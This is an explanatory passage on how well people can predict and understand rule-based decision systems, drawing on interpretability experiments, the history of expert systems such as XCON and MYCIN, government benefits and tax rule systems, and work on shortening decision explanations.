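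Even eight factors that do not interact can be too many. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that added up weighted factors. In the first experiment, some participants had a model that used two factors, floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others had one that used eight. Half of each group could see the formula. Everyone saw the same eight facts about the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model differed.

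People who saw the two-factor formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw the eight-factor formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Seeing every weight evidently did not help them understand the model.

People who could see a formula were also less likely to correct the model when it priced two unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high. This difference almost disappeared in the fourth experiment, when a note pointed out that the apartments were unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartments' details. Participants did not follow the simple, visible model more closely when it was right, either. People can therefore predict a model without knowing when to overrule it.

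### The human window

The British AI researcher Donald Michie argued that people can follow a program only if it falls within what he called the human window. A program can fall outside it by storing or calculating too much. A program that looks up positions in a complete table of chess endings does almost no calculation, but nobody could memorise the table. One that searches millions of positions before each move may store little chess knowledge, but its search is too long for a person to repeat. Human experts work between these extremes, using a moderate number of remembered patterns and a little calculation.

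Explicit rules can be too hard for people to follow either because there are too many to remember or because applying them takes too much calculation. A list of 8,192 separate rules has the first problem, and the Game of Life, which has very few rules, has the second. Counting the rules would reveal only the first problem.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tested a version of Michie's idea in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021). They taught people simple two-player games, giving some of them rules that a program had learned. The researchers proposed that such rules help only if a person can learn them and if applying them takes less mental work than solving the problem without them. People given rules that met both conditions played significantly better than people who learned without help, and people given rules that did not meet them played significantly worse. The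 experiments measured skill at the game, not whether people could predict the program, but they show that correct, readable rules can make people play worse.

### Is the number of parts the right measure?

Sabbatini (2026), in *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems*, proposes a more detailed measure than the number of rules. For a reader with no particular preferences, the formula is:

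effort = number of rules × average cost of a rule × order factor

A rule scores higher if it has more conditions, or if there are several ways to satisfy it. A single condition such as "the petal is longer than 5 centimetres" scores 2, one point for the variable and one for the number. The order factor is 1 if people can read the rules in any order. If the order matters, the factor is (s + 1)/2 for s rules, because someone reading the tenth rule has to remember that the first nine did not apply.

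Sabbatini calculates the effort for several small rule bases that classify iris flowers by their petals. The three below always give the same answers.

| Rule base | Rules | Average cost | Order factor | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered list using "and" and "or" | 3 | 2.67 | 2 | 16 |
| Unordered rules without "or" | 5 | 3.60 | 1 | 18 |
| Ordered list taken from a tree | 5 | 1.60 | 3 | 24 |

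The list with the simplest individual rules requires the most effort overall. Changing the weight of each part of the formula can also make it represent different readers. The list taken from the tree becomes the easiest of the three for an imagined non-expert who prefers simple rules and tolerates long lists, but it is by far the hardest for an imagined expert who dislikes long lists.

These scores are predictions, because Sabbatini chose the weights by hand and did not test the formula on human readers. The formula also leaves out conflicts and overlaps between rules, which are a major source of difficulty in large rule bases. Researchers could test its prediction that effort grows much faster than the number of rules. If an ordered list grew from five rules to a thousand and the average difficulty of a rule stayed the same, the effort would rise about 33,000-fold, compared with a 200-fold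 rise in the number of rules.

In a crowdsourcing study, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgements about how plausible rules learned by programs in four domains were as explanations. Researchers found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the domains people tended to prefer longer ones. The participants did not have to apply the rules. A longer rule may be more convincing because it gives more supporting detail, even if it takes more time to apply, so the result is compatible with the slower answers that Lage and colleagues recorded. But it means that users' approval is poor evidence that they understand a system.

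*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct challenge to counting parts. The researchers tested 1,250 people on 25 algorithms for ranking political posts in a social media feed, about 50 people per algorithm. Participants studied a ranked feed but received no description of the algorithm. They practised on ten pairs of posts with feedback, then predicted which post the algorithm would rank higher in each of 30 new pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

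The researchers expected people to succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions. The concept behind it had to come readily to mind, people had to be able to treat it as a single concept, and the algorithm had to apply it much as they would. The five algorithms that met all three conditions ranked posts by likes, recency, severe toxicity, factual presentation or writing quality. The last two relied on ratings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model whose calculations no person could work through by hand.

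Participants predicted these five algorithms with 85 percent accuracy on average, and with at least 79.6 percent accuracy on each. For the other twenty, their accuracy averaged 54 percent and never exceeded 61.6 percent. They failed to predict some of the simplest algorithms, such as one that counted first-person pronouns and another that calculated commas as a share of all punctuation.

This is strong evidence that the number of parts inside a system does not determine whether people can predict it. The short description "well-written posts come first" works because people already know what good writing is, even though they could not reduce it to a manageable set of rules. Similarly, an expert system with thousands of rules could be fairly predictable if together they captured a familiar idea, such as whether a borrower can afford a loan. People would predict its decisions wrongly where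 the rules departed from that idea.

The participants' failures with the simple algorithms are weaker evidence about expert systems, because the participants had to discover the rules. Anyone who knew that an algorithm counted pronouns could count them too. A more relevant failure involved an algorithm that ranked posts by good writing if they had more than the median number of likes, and by bad writing otherwise. Both factors were familiar, but the effect of writing quality depended on the number of likes. The participants weren't told this rule either, so the experiment cannot show how well they would have applied it.

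People can also predict an algorithm without understanding it. Among people assigned to the five predictable algorithms, only 61 percent gave a description that largely or completely matched the real one. Someone could predict the ranking by likes perfectly from replies, retweets or views, because all of these put the test posts in the same order. One participant scored 87 percent by placing the post with fewer words first, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Such a shortcut would fail if the posts changed, and it could not explain why the algorithm ranked a particular post highly.

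The test was fairly easy in one respect, because each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. The boundary between simple and complex concepts was also somewhat uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, people did better than the theory allowed at predicting an algorithm that divided likes by views. The researchers found that participants could have relied on other, correlated features. They dropped the algorithm from the new experiment, partly because it was unclear whether two features counted as one concept. They acknowledge that there is no obvious number of features at which an algorithm becomes too complicated.

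### From ten rules to ten thousand

The largest rule set in the size experiments by Lage and colleagues had ten rules, the models in the study by Slack and colleagues had at most five inputs, and the apartment model had eight factors. Applying these results to thousands of rules is a long extrapolation. If every extra rule continued to add about one second, answering one question with ten thousand rules in view would take about three hours. A person could spend that long on one important case, but a bank could not do so for every applicant. The real time could be much shorter, because people learn to skip irrelevant rules, or much longer, because they get tired and lose their place.

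Specialists should do better than the participants in these experiments, most of whom were laypeople with only minutes to learn an unfamiliar task. The people who maintain an expert system may have years of experience, notes and search tools. They also have more concepts for grouping facts. Popowski and colleagues point out that a physician may see several symptoms as one disorder, while a layperson sees a list of separate symptoms.

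However, most of the experimental models had a simpler structure than a large rule base. The aliens' rules worked independently, and the apartment model only added up its factors. Real rule bases contain exceptions and long chains of conclusions, so their readers may have to consider many rules together. The academics in Halford's study could not reliably consider four variables together, even with all the data in front of them. If such a problem can be divided into steps, notes and software can help specialists divide it.

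The experiments also did not test whether people could predict what would happen across all cases if somebody edited a rule, which is an important part of understanding a whole system. Slack and colleagues and Lage and colleagues changed one fact about a case and asked people what would happen, but kept the rules or model the same. Popowski and colleagues tested predictions across many cases, again with fixed algorithms.

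## What happened when expert systems grew to thousands of rules, and what helped?

Companies ran rule bases hundreds of times larger than those in the experiments, and the engineers who maintained them described what became difficult. Before such systems existed, the mathematician Wiener (1960) feared in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that automatic programming methods would leave designers and operators with little understanding of how a machine reached many of its conclusions. He was thinking especially of machines that learn, and he worried that people might notice an unwanted result too late to prevent it.

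Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, extended the worry to ordinary software in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that many people had patched large programs over many years, until nobody understood them. He expected that nobody would then know the rules behind the programs' decisions, and that nobody would dare to change the programs much, so they could only grow.

### Configuring computers with R1

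Digital Equipment Corporation let its customers choose their own combinations of parts, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for a VAX-11 computer had about 90 components. Someone had to check that they would work together, add whatever was missing, and decide where in the cabinets each part would go. Digital tried three times to automate this work with ordinary software and failed. Bobrow and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the difficulty of understanding how the pieces of those programs interacted, which explicit rules were supposed to solve.

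John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began building a rule-based program, R1, in December 1978. Digital later renamed it XCON. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, paraphrases one of its rules, which has six conditions:

- the program is currently assigning a power supply;
- a cabinet contains a module of a certain kind;
- the module's position in the cabinet is known;
- the cabinet has space for a power supply;
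- no power supply is available;
- the voltage and frequency of the components are known.

If all six hold, the program finds a power supply of that voltage and frequency and adds it to the order.

Anyone who knows what a power supply is can follow this rule. But the first of its six conditions refers to what the program is doing, and only the other five describe the computer. McDermott had divided the job into subtasks, or contexts, and most rules could match only while their context was active. Other rules opened the next context when one was finished. If two rules matched and one used all the data the other used plus some more, the engine chose the more detailed rule. An author could therefore override an older rule without editing it, by adding a more detailed one.

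McDermott (1980) describes a version of R1 with 772 rules. It applied rules an average of 1,056 times for each of 50 test orders. After each rule, an average of three others could come next. The rules' conditions were nearly always precise enough for the program to choose the right one, so it seldom had to backtrack.

Six experts checked those 50 orders. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, recalls that they spent eight hours on the first, two on the second, and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. After the system entered regular use, staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders between May and December 1980. The causes were split fairly evenly among wrong data about parts, wrong rules, missing rules, wrong input, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules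 therefore caused problems in about one order in six. By 1986, according to Bobrow and colleagues, XCON was configuring over 97 percent of the VAX-11 orders Digital received.

### From 250 rules to 10,000

The prototype could handle simple orders with about 250 rules. Five months later it had about 750, and McDermott was surprised that special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The system kept growing after Digital's own staff took over. Polit's *R1 and Beyond* gives an internal company figure of 2,500 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives 6,200, and the University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System* gives a later count.

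| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | about 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

The jump between 1986 and 1987 is suspiciously large. The two sources may have counted differently or used figures from different dates, but the overall trend is clear.

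Much of the growth came from what the job required. Bobrow and colleagues classified some 2,500 rules that Digital's engineers and their university partners had added. About half refined what the program already did, 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, and about 15 percent gave the program extra work, such as laying out cables and arranging racks on the floor. Digital also kept changing its products, so about half of the program's 6,200 rules changed every year, or roughly 12 per working day.

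Soloway and colleagues say that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming more and more difficult to change. Weizenbaum's second prediction therefore came only partly true. XCON grew and was expensive to change, but it kept working while Digital's engineers changed thousands of its rules a year.

### Why the rules became hard to change

One source of the trouble was that some rules mixed conditions about hardware with conditions that controlled the order of work. The University of Auckland reproduces an example from a later version of XCON, a rule with 14 conditions and five actions that places a certain kind of disk drive in a cabinet. One condition excludes five models of computer. At least six of the 14 concern what the program should already have done or not yet have done. For example, the rule requires that no disk of another kind is still waiting for a place and that no disk space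 is left in another kind of cabinet, because the program should deal with those disks and fill those cabinets first.

Without the accompanying comments, a reader could easily mistake such a condition for a fact about electronics. The rule also relies on other rules, which it does not name, to do the earlier work, so changing one of them can make the rule apply too early or not at all.

Neumann reports that XCON's developers found it increasingly hard to make rules apply in the right order. Over the years they had used various tricks to force the order, and had made some rules serve more than one situation. Anyone changing a rule could not be sure what it had originally been for. Neumann blames the use of rules to impose an order on the whole job, when rules suit problems in which the order of steps matters little. He thinks this might work in a small system. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991),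 in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and similarly blame rules whose function nobody had stated.

Piecemeal growth made large rule bases even harder to understand. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in a newer version of its language and reduced it from about 750 rules to about 500, even though the new program could do more. They dropped about 100 unnecessary rules that tested whether a subtask was finished, and saved another 50 by improving how the program looked up parts. They removed about 150 more by cutting repetition, replacing groups of special rules with general ones, and simplifying the method. They also added about 50 new rules. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit is probably unavoidable in such a field, but tends to produce a convoluted rule base that maintainers find less intelligible.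 He expected R1 to need more than one such rewrite.

So R1 was hard to read in 1980 partly because of how it was written. Four people found a shorter description of the same task with about four months of combined work. They could do this only because experts had by then supplied most of the knowledge and the program was still small enough for a few people to rethink.

Lack of training also played a part. According to Polit, nobody in Digital's first maintenance group knew the program's language at the start, and the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take charge of its roughly 1,000 rules. Digital later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Training did not solve the whole problem. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues write in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that the product knowledge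 was too complex for one person to maintain, so Digital divided the rules among specialists.

All these complaints are about changing the rules, which requires understanding the whole system. They do not show that engineers could no longer find out why XCON had put a part in a particular slot. Engineers could do this at least in the early days. When an expert criticised a configuration, McDermott would find the rule responsible, ask what was wrong with its conditions, and then correct the rule or split it in two.

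The contexts would have helped people understand particular decisions even in a much larger system. Neumann prints part of a trace in which about 200 steps appear as some thirty named subtasks, such as filling memory slots or assigning a power supply, so someone with a question about a power supply would know roughly where to look. Testing whether this still worked with 6,200 rules would have required giving engineers finished configurations and asking them to explain particular placements. The difficulty of editing the rules is poor evidence either way about whether engineers could have done so.

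### Making the order explicit

As a remedy, Digital's engineers began rewriting XCON in a new rule language called RIME. Neumann describes three main features. Developers could assign rules with a common purpose to a "problem space" for a subtask. They could also give that space a method, or fixed sequence of steps. Templates allowed only certain categories of rule, which discouraged the old tricks.

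A common method had four steps: propose possible actions, eliminate unsuitable ones, apply what remains, and evaluate the result. To add a power supply, the program might list the candidates, discard those with the wrong voltage, install one, and check whether any module still lacked power. A maintainer who opens a rule in the "eliminate" group knows when the program will use it and which other rules to compare it with. In the old version, they would have had to infer this from the rule's conditions.

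This addresses the fault that XCON's developers had complained of, and there is good reason to think it helped, though how much is less clear. When Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME in 1987, Digital was still writing the new version, so they were evaluating its potential. Bachant (1988), in *RIME*, presents the language as preliminary work. She observes that people understood XCON's task in the sense that they used the program every day and it performed well, but that this understanding seemed incomplete once they considered building a tool to collect its rules. Better organisation also did not stop XCON from growing, and it passed 10,000 rules that year.

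Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, had given a general reason why modules should help. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) argued that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that their parts interact strongly within each subsystem but only weakly between subsystems. In the short run, people can study one subsystem almost as if the others did not exist, and over longer periods they need to know only the others' overall effect. Simon suggested that complex systems without this structure might largely be beyond our understanding.

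A base of 6,200 rules contains about 19.2 million pairs that might interact. If engineers could split it into 62 modules of 100 rules, with each module affecting the others only as a unit, that would leave 306,900 pairs of rules within modules and 1,891 pairs of modules, or 1.6 percent of the original number. A specialist responsible for one module would have to consider 4,950 internal pairs and 61 neighbouring modules.

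How much modules help depends on how weakly they are linked. McDermott described configuration as a set of "loosely coupled" subtasks, so XCON was a promising candidate for division into modules. But in Neumann's trace, the program enters the power-supply subtask six times in about 200 steps, evidently because each new batch of parts may need more power. Changing how the program fills memory slots may therefore change how many power supplies it orders. Dividing rules into files will not make them much easier to understand if all the parts of the subject depend on one another.

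AT&T's engineers removed the order of work from most of the knowledge in PROSE, their configurator for telephone equipment, by storing facts about products as constraints. For example, one kind of shelf had seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack shared, so it could hold at most seven packs of the two kinds combined, whatever the stage of the job. The engineers could use the same constraint to produce a configuration or to check one that a customer had drawn up, and the software caught many contradictions in the knowledge before anyone ran the configurator. Wright and colleagues report that product specialists could follow the knowledge with a little help, although some products changed almost as fast as Digital's. They built PROSE themselves and did not compare how well people could follow it and XCON. Still, their account supports Neumann's diagnosis and suggests that facts about products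 are easier to review when they are kept separate from the order of work.

### Adding exceptions without seeing the whole

After years of maintaining an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests, Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney concluded that experts are bad at stating general rules but good at explaining why one case differs from another. They developed ripple-down rules, in which an author corrects a mistake by attaching an exception to the rule that caused it.

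Suppose Rule 4 in the loan system from earlier, which refuses high-risk applicants with little in savings, turns away a customer of ten years whom the bank wants to accept. The program has kept the case that prompted Rule 4, and it shows the person correcting the rule how the two applicants differ. That person picks the difference that matters and adds the exception "unless the applicant has banked here for ten years." The program checks this exception only after Rule 4 has matched, so the exception cannot affect anyone whom Rule 4 would not have refused, and the person adding it does not need to read the other rules.

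The structure also determines where the exception goes, so the author does not have to choose a position for it, as in an ordinary rule list. The exception must rest on something that distinguishes the two cases, so the decision about the original applicant does not change. But Rule 4 may have rightly refused other people who had also banked there for ten years, and they will now get loans unless somebody notices and adds an exception to the exception.

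Pathologists at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used this method in the 1990s to build PEIRS, which added comments to laboratory reports. They wrote more than 2,000 rules without a specialist programmer to organise the knowledge. This is impressive because Digital's trained staff had so much trouble with rule bases of similar size, although interpreting a test result involves much less planning than configuring a computer.

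Ripple-down rules limit how far the effects of an edit can spread, which is part of what a manager needs from understanding the whole system. They do little to help with the other part, predicting decisions across cases. If a bank had five rules that refused loans, the people writing the rules might have to attach the ten-year exception to each, probably at different times and in slightly different words. The finished system would be a deep tangle of exceptions that nobody had planned, although each decision would follow a single, often short, path through it.

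### Merging similar rules

If the rules already exist and nobody wants to rewrite them, a summary may help. *Re-interpreting rules interpretability* (Adilova, Kamp and colleagues, 2023) deals with models that are explainable in principle but too large to explain in practice, such as learned sets of hundreds of rules. The paper's program merges rules with similar conclusions into broader "union" rules. These only describe the original model, which still makes the decisions.

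Their example concerns how long someone walks in different weather. One rule gives 35 to 40 minutes for wind up to 5 kilometres per hour, and another gives 30 to 35 minutes for wind between 5 and 10. If the reader accepts a spread of ten minutes, the program can merge these into one rule that gives 30 to 40 minutes for wind up to 10 kilometres per hour. But a third rule gives 25 to 30 minutes for wind between 8 and 10. The merged rule covers those conditions but gives a different time, so the third rule counts as an exception.

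The researchers measure the loss with a coherence coefficient:

coherence = rules covered correctly / all rules covered

The merged rule covers four rules, including itself, and gets three right, so its coherence is 0.75. The user chooses the lowest acceptable coherence. A value of 1 allows no exceptions, and lower values allow shorter and rougher summaries. The user can also open any merged rule to see the rules that went into it.

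This misleads readers less than replacing a large model with a small one that happens to give similar answers, because they can see where each part of the summary came from. But the coefficient counts rules rather than cases, so a merged rule with a coherence of 0.95 might be wrong about a handful of applicants or about most of them, depending on how many fall under the exceptions. The method also assumes that each rule leads directly from the facts of a case to a conclusion. XCON's rules changed the working facts and depended on one another's timing, so a program could not safely merge them by comparing their conditions, and McDermott's team had to understand the job before they could generalise the rules.

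### Benefits rules in Colorado and Arkansas

A wrong decision by Digital's XCON usually resulted in a missing cable. When governments use rules to decide who gets public benefits, the people affected seldom have the experts and records that Digital had. It is also easy to blame complexity for failures that had other causes.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron found that programmers had entered more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One of these rules denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in federal or state law.

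That rule is easy to understand, and a lawyer who read it beside the statute would see the mistake at once. The immediate cause of the wrong decisions was that programmers had translated the law into code incorrectly, which changed policy without anyone's approval. Secrecy made the problem worse because claimants and their lawyers could not readily read the rules. Citron recommended that agencies open such systems to inspection and test them. A small system with the same rule would have refused the same patients, though complexity probably helped the errors survive, since 900 mistakes are easier to overlook in a large rule base than in a small one.

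In 2016 Arkansas started using a formula to set the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid. Until then, nurses had used their own judgement. Under the new system, a nurse asked each person more than 280 questions, and software used some of the answers to sort people into 23 groups with different allowances. Many people lost hours. Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) that the nurses could not tell them why.

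Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas challenged the cuts. The court case revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, which had led to wrong results for hundreds of people. In 2018 a state judge ordered the department to stop using the formula because it had not given the public proper notice.

The formula was too complicated for most recipients to work out from a letter, and few nurses could have done it from memory. But specialists who had the rules and the answers could follow individual cases well enough to find the error. Recipients could not understand the decisions mainly because nobody had given them the formula or access to anyone who could explain it. The mistake about cerebral palsy was a separate fault, and even a clear explanation of the software would have included the same mistake.

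### France's income tax program

Large hand-written rule systems are still in daily use. The French tax administration calculates the income tax of about 40 million households with a program written in M, a language it created in 1990. The program has tens of thousands of lines that define thousands of variables, and officials revise it every year as the law changes.

Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko studied it in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021) and found problems similar to XCON's. The program had become increasingly hard to maintain, and staff had resorted to workarounds to implement recent changes in the law. As with XCON, the order of work was a difficulty. French law sometimes requires the administration to calculate a household's tax several times under different assumptions and compare the results. M had no good way to express this, so programmers had put the sequence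 into separate code in another language. The administration published the M rules but not that code, so outsiders could not fully reproduce the official results. The researchers wrote a small language for stating the sequence explicitly, much as RIME did for XCON, and checked their version against the administration's tests.

Taxpayers do not have to read any of this. Their tax notice sets out the main steps from declared income to the amount due, and they can enter different figures in an official online simulator. French law also entitles people to ask how an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision about them. The authority must tell them which data it used, which parameters and weights it applied to their situation, and what operations it carried out.

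Most households need only a small part of the program. When Merigoux and colleagues set their compiler to assume that most boxes on the tax return were empty, as they are for someone with only a salary, it could discard the great majority of the calculation. An employee who wonders why her tax went up can therefore get an answer of manageable length, but a member of parliament who wants to know what an amendment would do to all 40 million households has to run a simulation.

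## Does a record of the rules used make a decision comprehensible?

French officials can tell a household how the tax program calculated its bill because the program follows explicit operations that they can list. Any expert system can likewise keep a trace of the rules it uses. The argument for relying on traces is that their length depends on the case, not on the size of the rule base. If a bank added 5,000 rules about farms and fishing boats to the five-rule loan system, and none of them matched the refused applicant's case, her trace would still have four steps.

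The record shows the rule that somebody wrote for each step and the facts that triggered it, so people can dispute specific points. An applicant can show that the bank recorded the wrong income. A lawyer can compare a rule with the law, and an engineer can find the faulty rule behind a bad result, as McDermott did with R1.

### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN had a few hundred rules, and its explanations became the model for most commercial expert systems. A physician could reply to any of its questions by typing WHY. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a consultation about a patient with meningitis. When the program asked whether the patient was a "compromised host" (had weakened defences against infection), the physician typed WHY three times before answering.

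| Request | Goal at that point | Rule cited |
|---|---|---|
| First WHY | Find out whether the patient is immunosuppressed | Rule 343: a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed |
| Second WHY | Find out whether the patient has received corticosteroids | Rule 395: a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids |
| Third WHY | Find out which organisms are causing the infection | Rule 543: in bacterial meningitis with only circumstantial evidence, corticosteroids point to *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1) |

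The program answered a WHY question by looking up the rule that needed the requested fact and reporting what that rule would conclude. Each further WHY moved the explanation one rule closer to the main goal. HOW questions went in the opposite direction, from a conclusion back to the rule and facts that supported it.

The physician finally answered that the patient was not a compromised host, and later asked how the program had concluded that the patient had not received steroids. Its reply cited Rule 395 and the earlier question. The program had inferred this from the physician's more general answer, without a question about steroids. A physician who knew that the patient was taking steroids could have spotted the mistake immediately and known which answer to correct.

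Explanations generated from the rules also stay faithful to the program, because they change whenever the rules do. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compares them with "canned" explanations, which programmers write in advance and attach to parts of the code. A canned explanation can become false if someone edits the code and forgets to update the text.

### What students could not learn from the rules

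Clancey built GUIDON, a program to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. Because the rules came from experts and the program could explain its steps, he expected students to understand the rules and find them useful. He was surprised by how little the explanations could help students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) also reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify.

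Rule 535 illustrates the trouble. It has five conditions:

1. the infection is meningitis;
2. only circumstantial evidence is available;
3. the meningitis is bacterial;
4. the patient is over 17;
5. the patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, the program concludes that there is some evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

The conditions look alike, but only the fifth is the evidence the rule is about. The first three describe when the rule applies, and their order also controls the consultation. Because the program checks conditions in sequence, it determines whether the patient has meningitis before it considers whether the meningitis is bacterial. Moving from the general to the specific is a sensible way to diagnose, but the program contains no statement of this strategy and cannot explain it.

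The fourth condition uses the patient's age to avoid a pointless question, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. A newcomer might mistake 17 for a medical threshold. Swapping the fourth and fifth conditions would not change any of the rule's conclusions, but the program would start asking whether small children are alcoholics.

The rule also leaves out the medical reason. Alcoholics may breathe in secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs, and their defences are weaker. Clancey points out that even this explanation depends on knowing that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and can travel through the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

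Physicians sometimes need such reasons to know when to break a rule. Another MYCIN rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. A physician must know this to judge that stained teeth are the lesser harm when an infection might kill a child and nothing else will treat it. The reasons can be hard to write down, however. Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

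Elsewhere, students might look for a reason where there was none. In one consultation, the program asked about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcohol, ear infections and burns, among other things. The questions came in that sequence because the program tried its rules in numerical order, which depended on when the authors had entered them. Readers could not tell from the notation that this order was meaningless, while the order of conditions within a rule could reflect careful thought.

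Clancey's evidence comes from extensive work with the rules, not from a controlled test. He and a colleague reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, and needed many hours with the people who wrote them to untangle them. MYCIN used only about 40 rules to diagnose bacterial meningitis, so size was not the main obstacle, and a system with half as many rules would have had the same gaps.

A physician can follow how MYCIN reached its advice without knowing why tetracycline harms children, so the trace still lets them comprehend a single decision. But a maintainer who doesn't know why a rule contains a condition cannot reliably predict what removing that condition will do.

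### Recording the reasons while building the program

Swartout tried to preserve the reasons that a record of the rules leaves out. He worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that helped physicians set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to use the program and say their questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program could not answer, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

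The program could list what it had done, but the list mixed medical steps with internal bookkeeping. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, for example, it reported adding the condition to its "reasons of reduction" and setting a factor to 0.67. A physician would have to guess that this meant a smaller dose. Swartout compares such a program to a cake recipe, which a baker can follow without knowing why it includes baking powder.

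His system, XPLAIN, starts from the knowledge a programmer would have used. It is given medical facts, such as that low potassium and too much digitalis can both cause a dangerous heart rhythm, and general principles, such as reducing the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that can cause the same danger. XPLAIN combines these to write the advisor's code, and records which facts and principles produced each part.

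When a physician asks why the advisor needs the potassium level, XPLAIN looks up this record and describes the danger that low potassium and digitalis share. If the physician then asks about calcium, it gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity. It can also leave out steps marked as bookkeeping.

XPLAIN's approach is a good remedy for the problem Clancey found, but it only supplies reasons that somebody has put in. The sample explanations give a reason for reducing the dose, but not for the size of the reduction. Reasons for separate adjustments don't determine how to combine them. If a patient has both low potassium and high calcium, the program could reduce the dose once or twice, and XPLAIN needs a further principle to choose. For digitalis, the right choice is to reduce it twice. Anyone building a large rule base would have to explain many such interactions as well as the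 individual rules.

### Tests that did not matter

A trace may be faithful and well justified but still include steps that made no difference. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) shows why with a small logical formula, restated here as a loan policy. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has both a steady job and savings, or both a guarantor and low debts. A decision tree asks about the job, savings, guarantor and debts, in that order.

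A decision tree approves a loan for an applicant after checking four facts about her: she has a steady job, no savings, a guarantor and low debts. The guarantor and low debts would have been enough, whatever her job and savings. But the tree had to check her job first because some applicants qualify through their job and savings, and removing any of its questions would make it wrong about somebody. The record of her approval therefore includes her lack of savings, which she might mistake for a reason.

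The gap widens as the policy grows. With ten such pairs of factors, a tree built this way has 2,046 questions, and one of its paths covers all 20 factors even though the last two answers are enough to determine the decision. Ten rules with two conditions each would make the same decisions, and a trace could cite just the rule that matched. The path is therefore long because of the tree format rather than the difficulty of the policy.

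A trace of the rules used can also show too little. When Rule 5 of the loan system approves an applicant by default, the trace may list only that rule, without identifying which facts kept Rule 4 from matching.

Unnecessary tests are common in practice. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) trained trees on 67 public datasets with two tree-building programs. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths in the first program's trees and 46.9 percent in the second's contained at least one unnecessary test. The researchers limited the first program's trees to six levels, so even fairly shallow trees had the problem.

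A computer can remove these tests by checking each test on the path in turn. If the remaining answers guarantee the same decision whatever the answer to that test, it drops the test. This took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the first program and 0.29 seconds for the second. A lender that explains decisions by reading out paths could therefore give shorter explanations with little extra computation.

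### The difficulty of finding the shortest reason

Removing unnecessary facts one at a time does not always produce the shortest reason. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a guarantor, and also anyone with both a job and savings. For an applicant with all three, removing the guarantor first leaves the job and savings, which together are a sufficient reason (a set of facts that determines the decision). Neither can then be removed, although the guarantor alone is a shorter sufficient reason.

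*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about different models whose factors are all yes-or-no. In the table, "quick" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse this decision? | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
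| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | Quick | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many possible cases with these facts would the model approve? | #P-complete | Quick | #P-complete |

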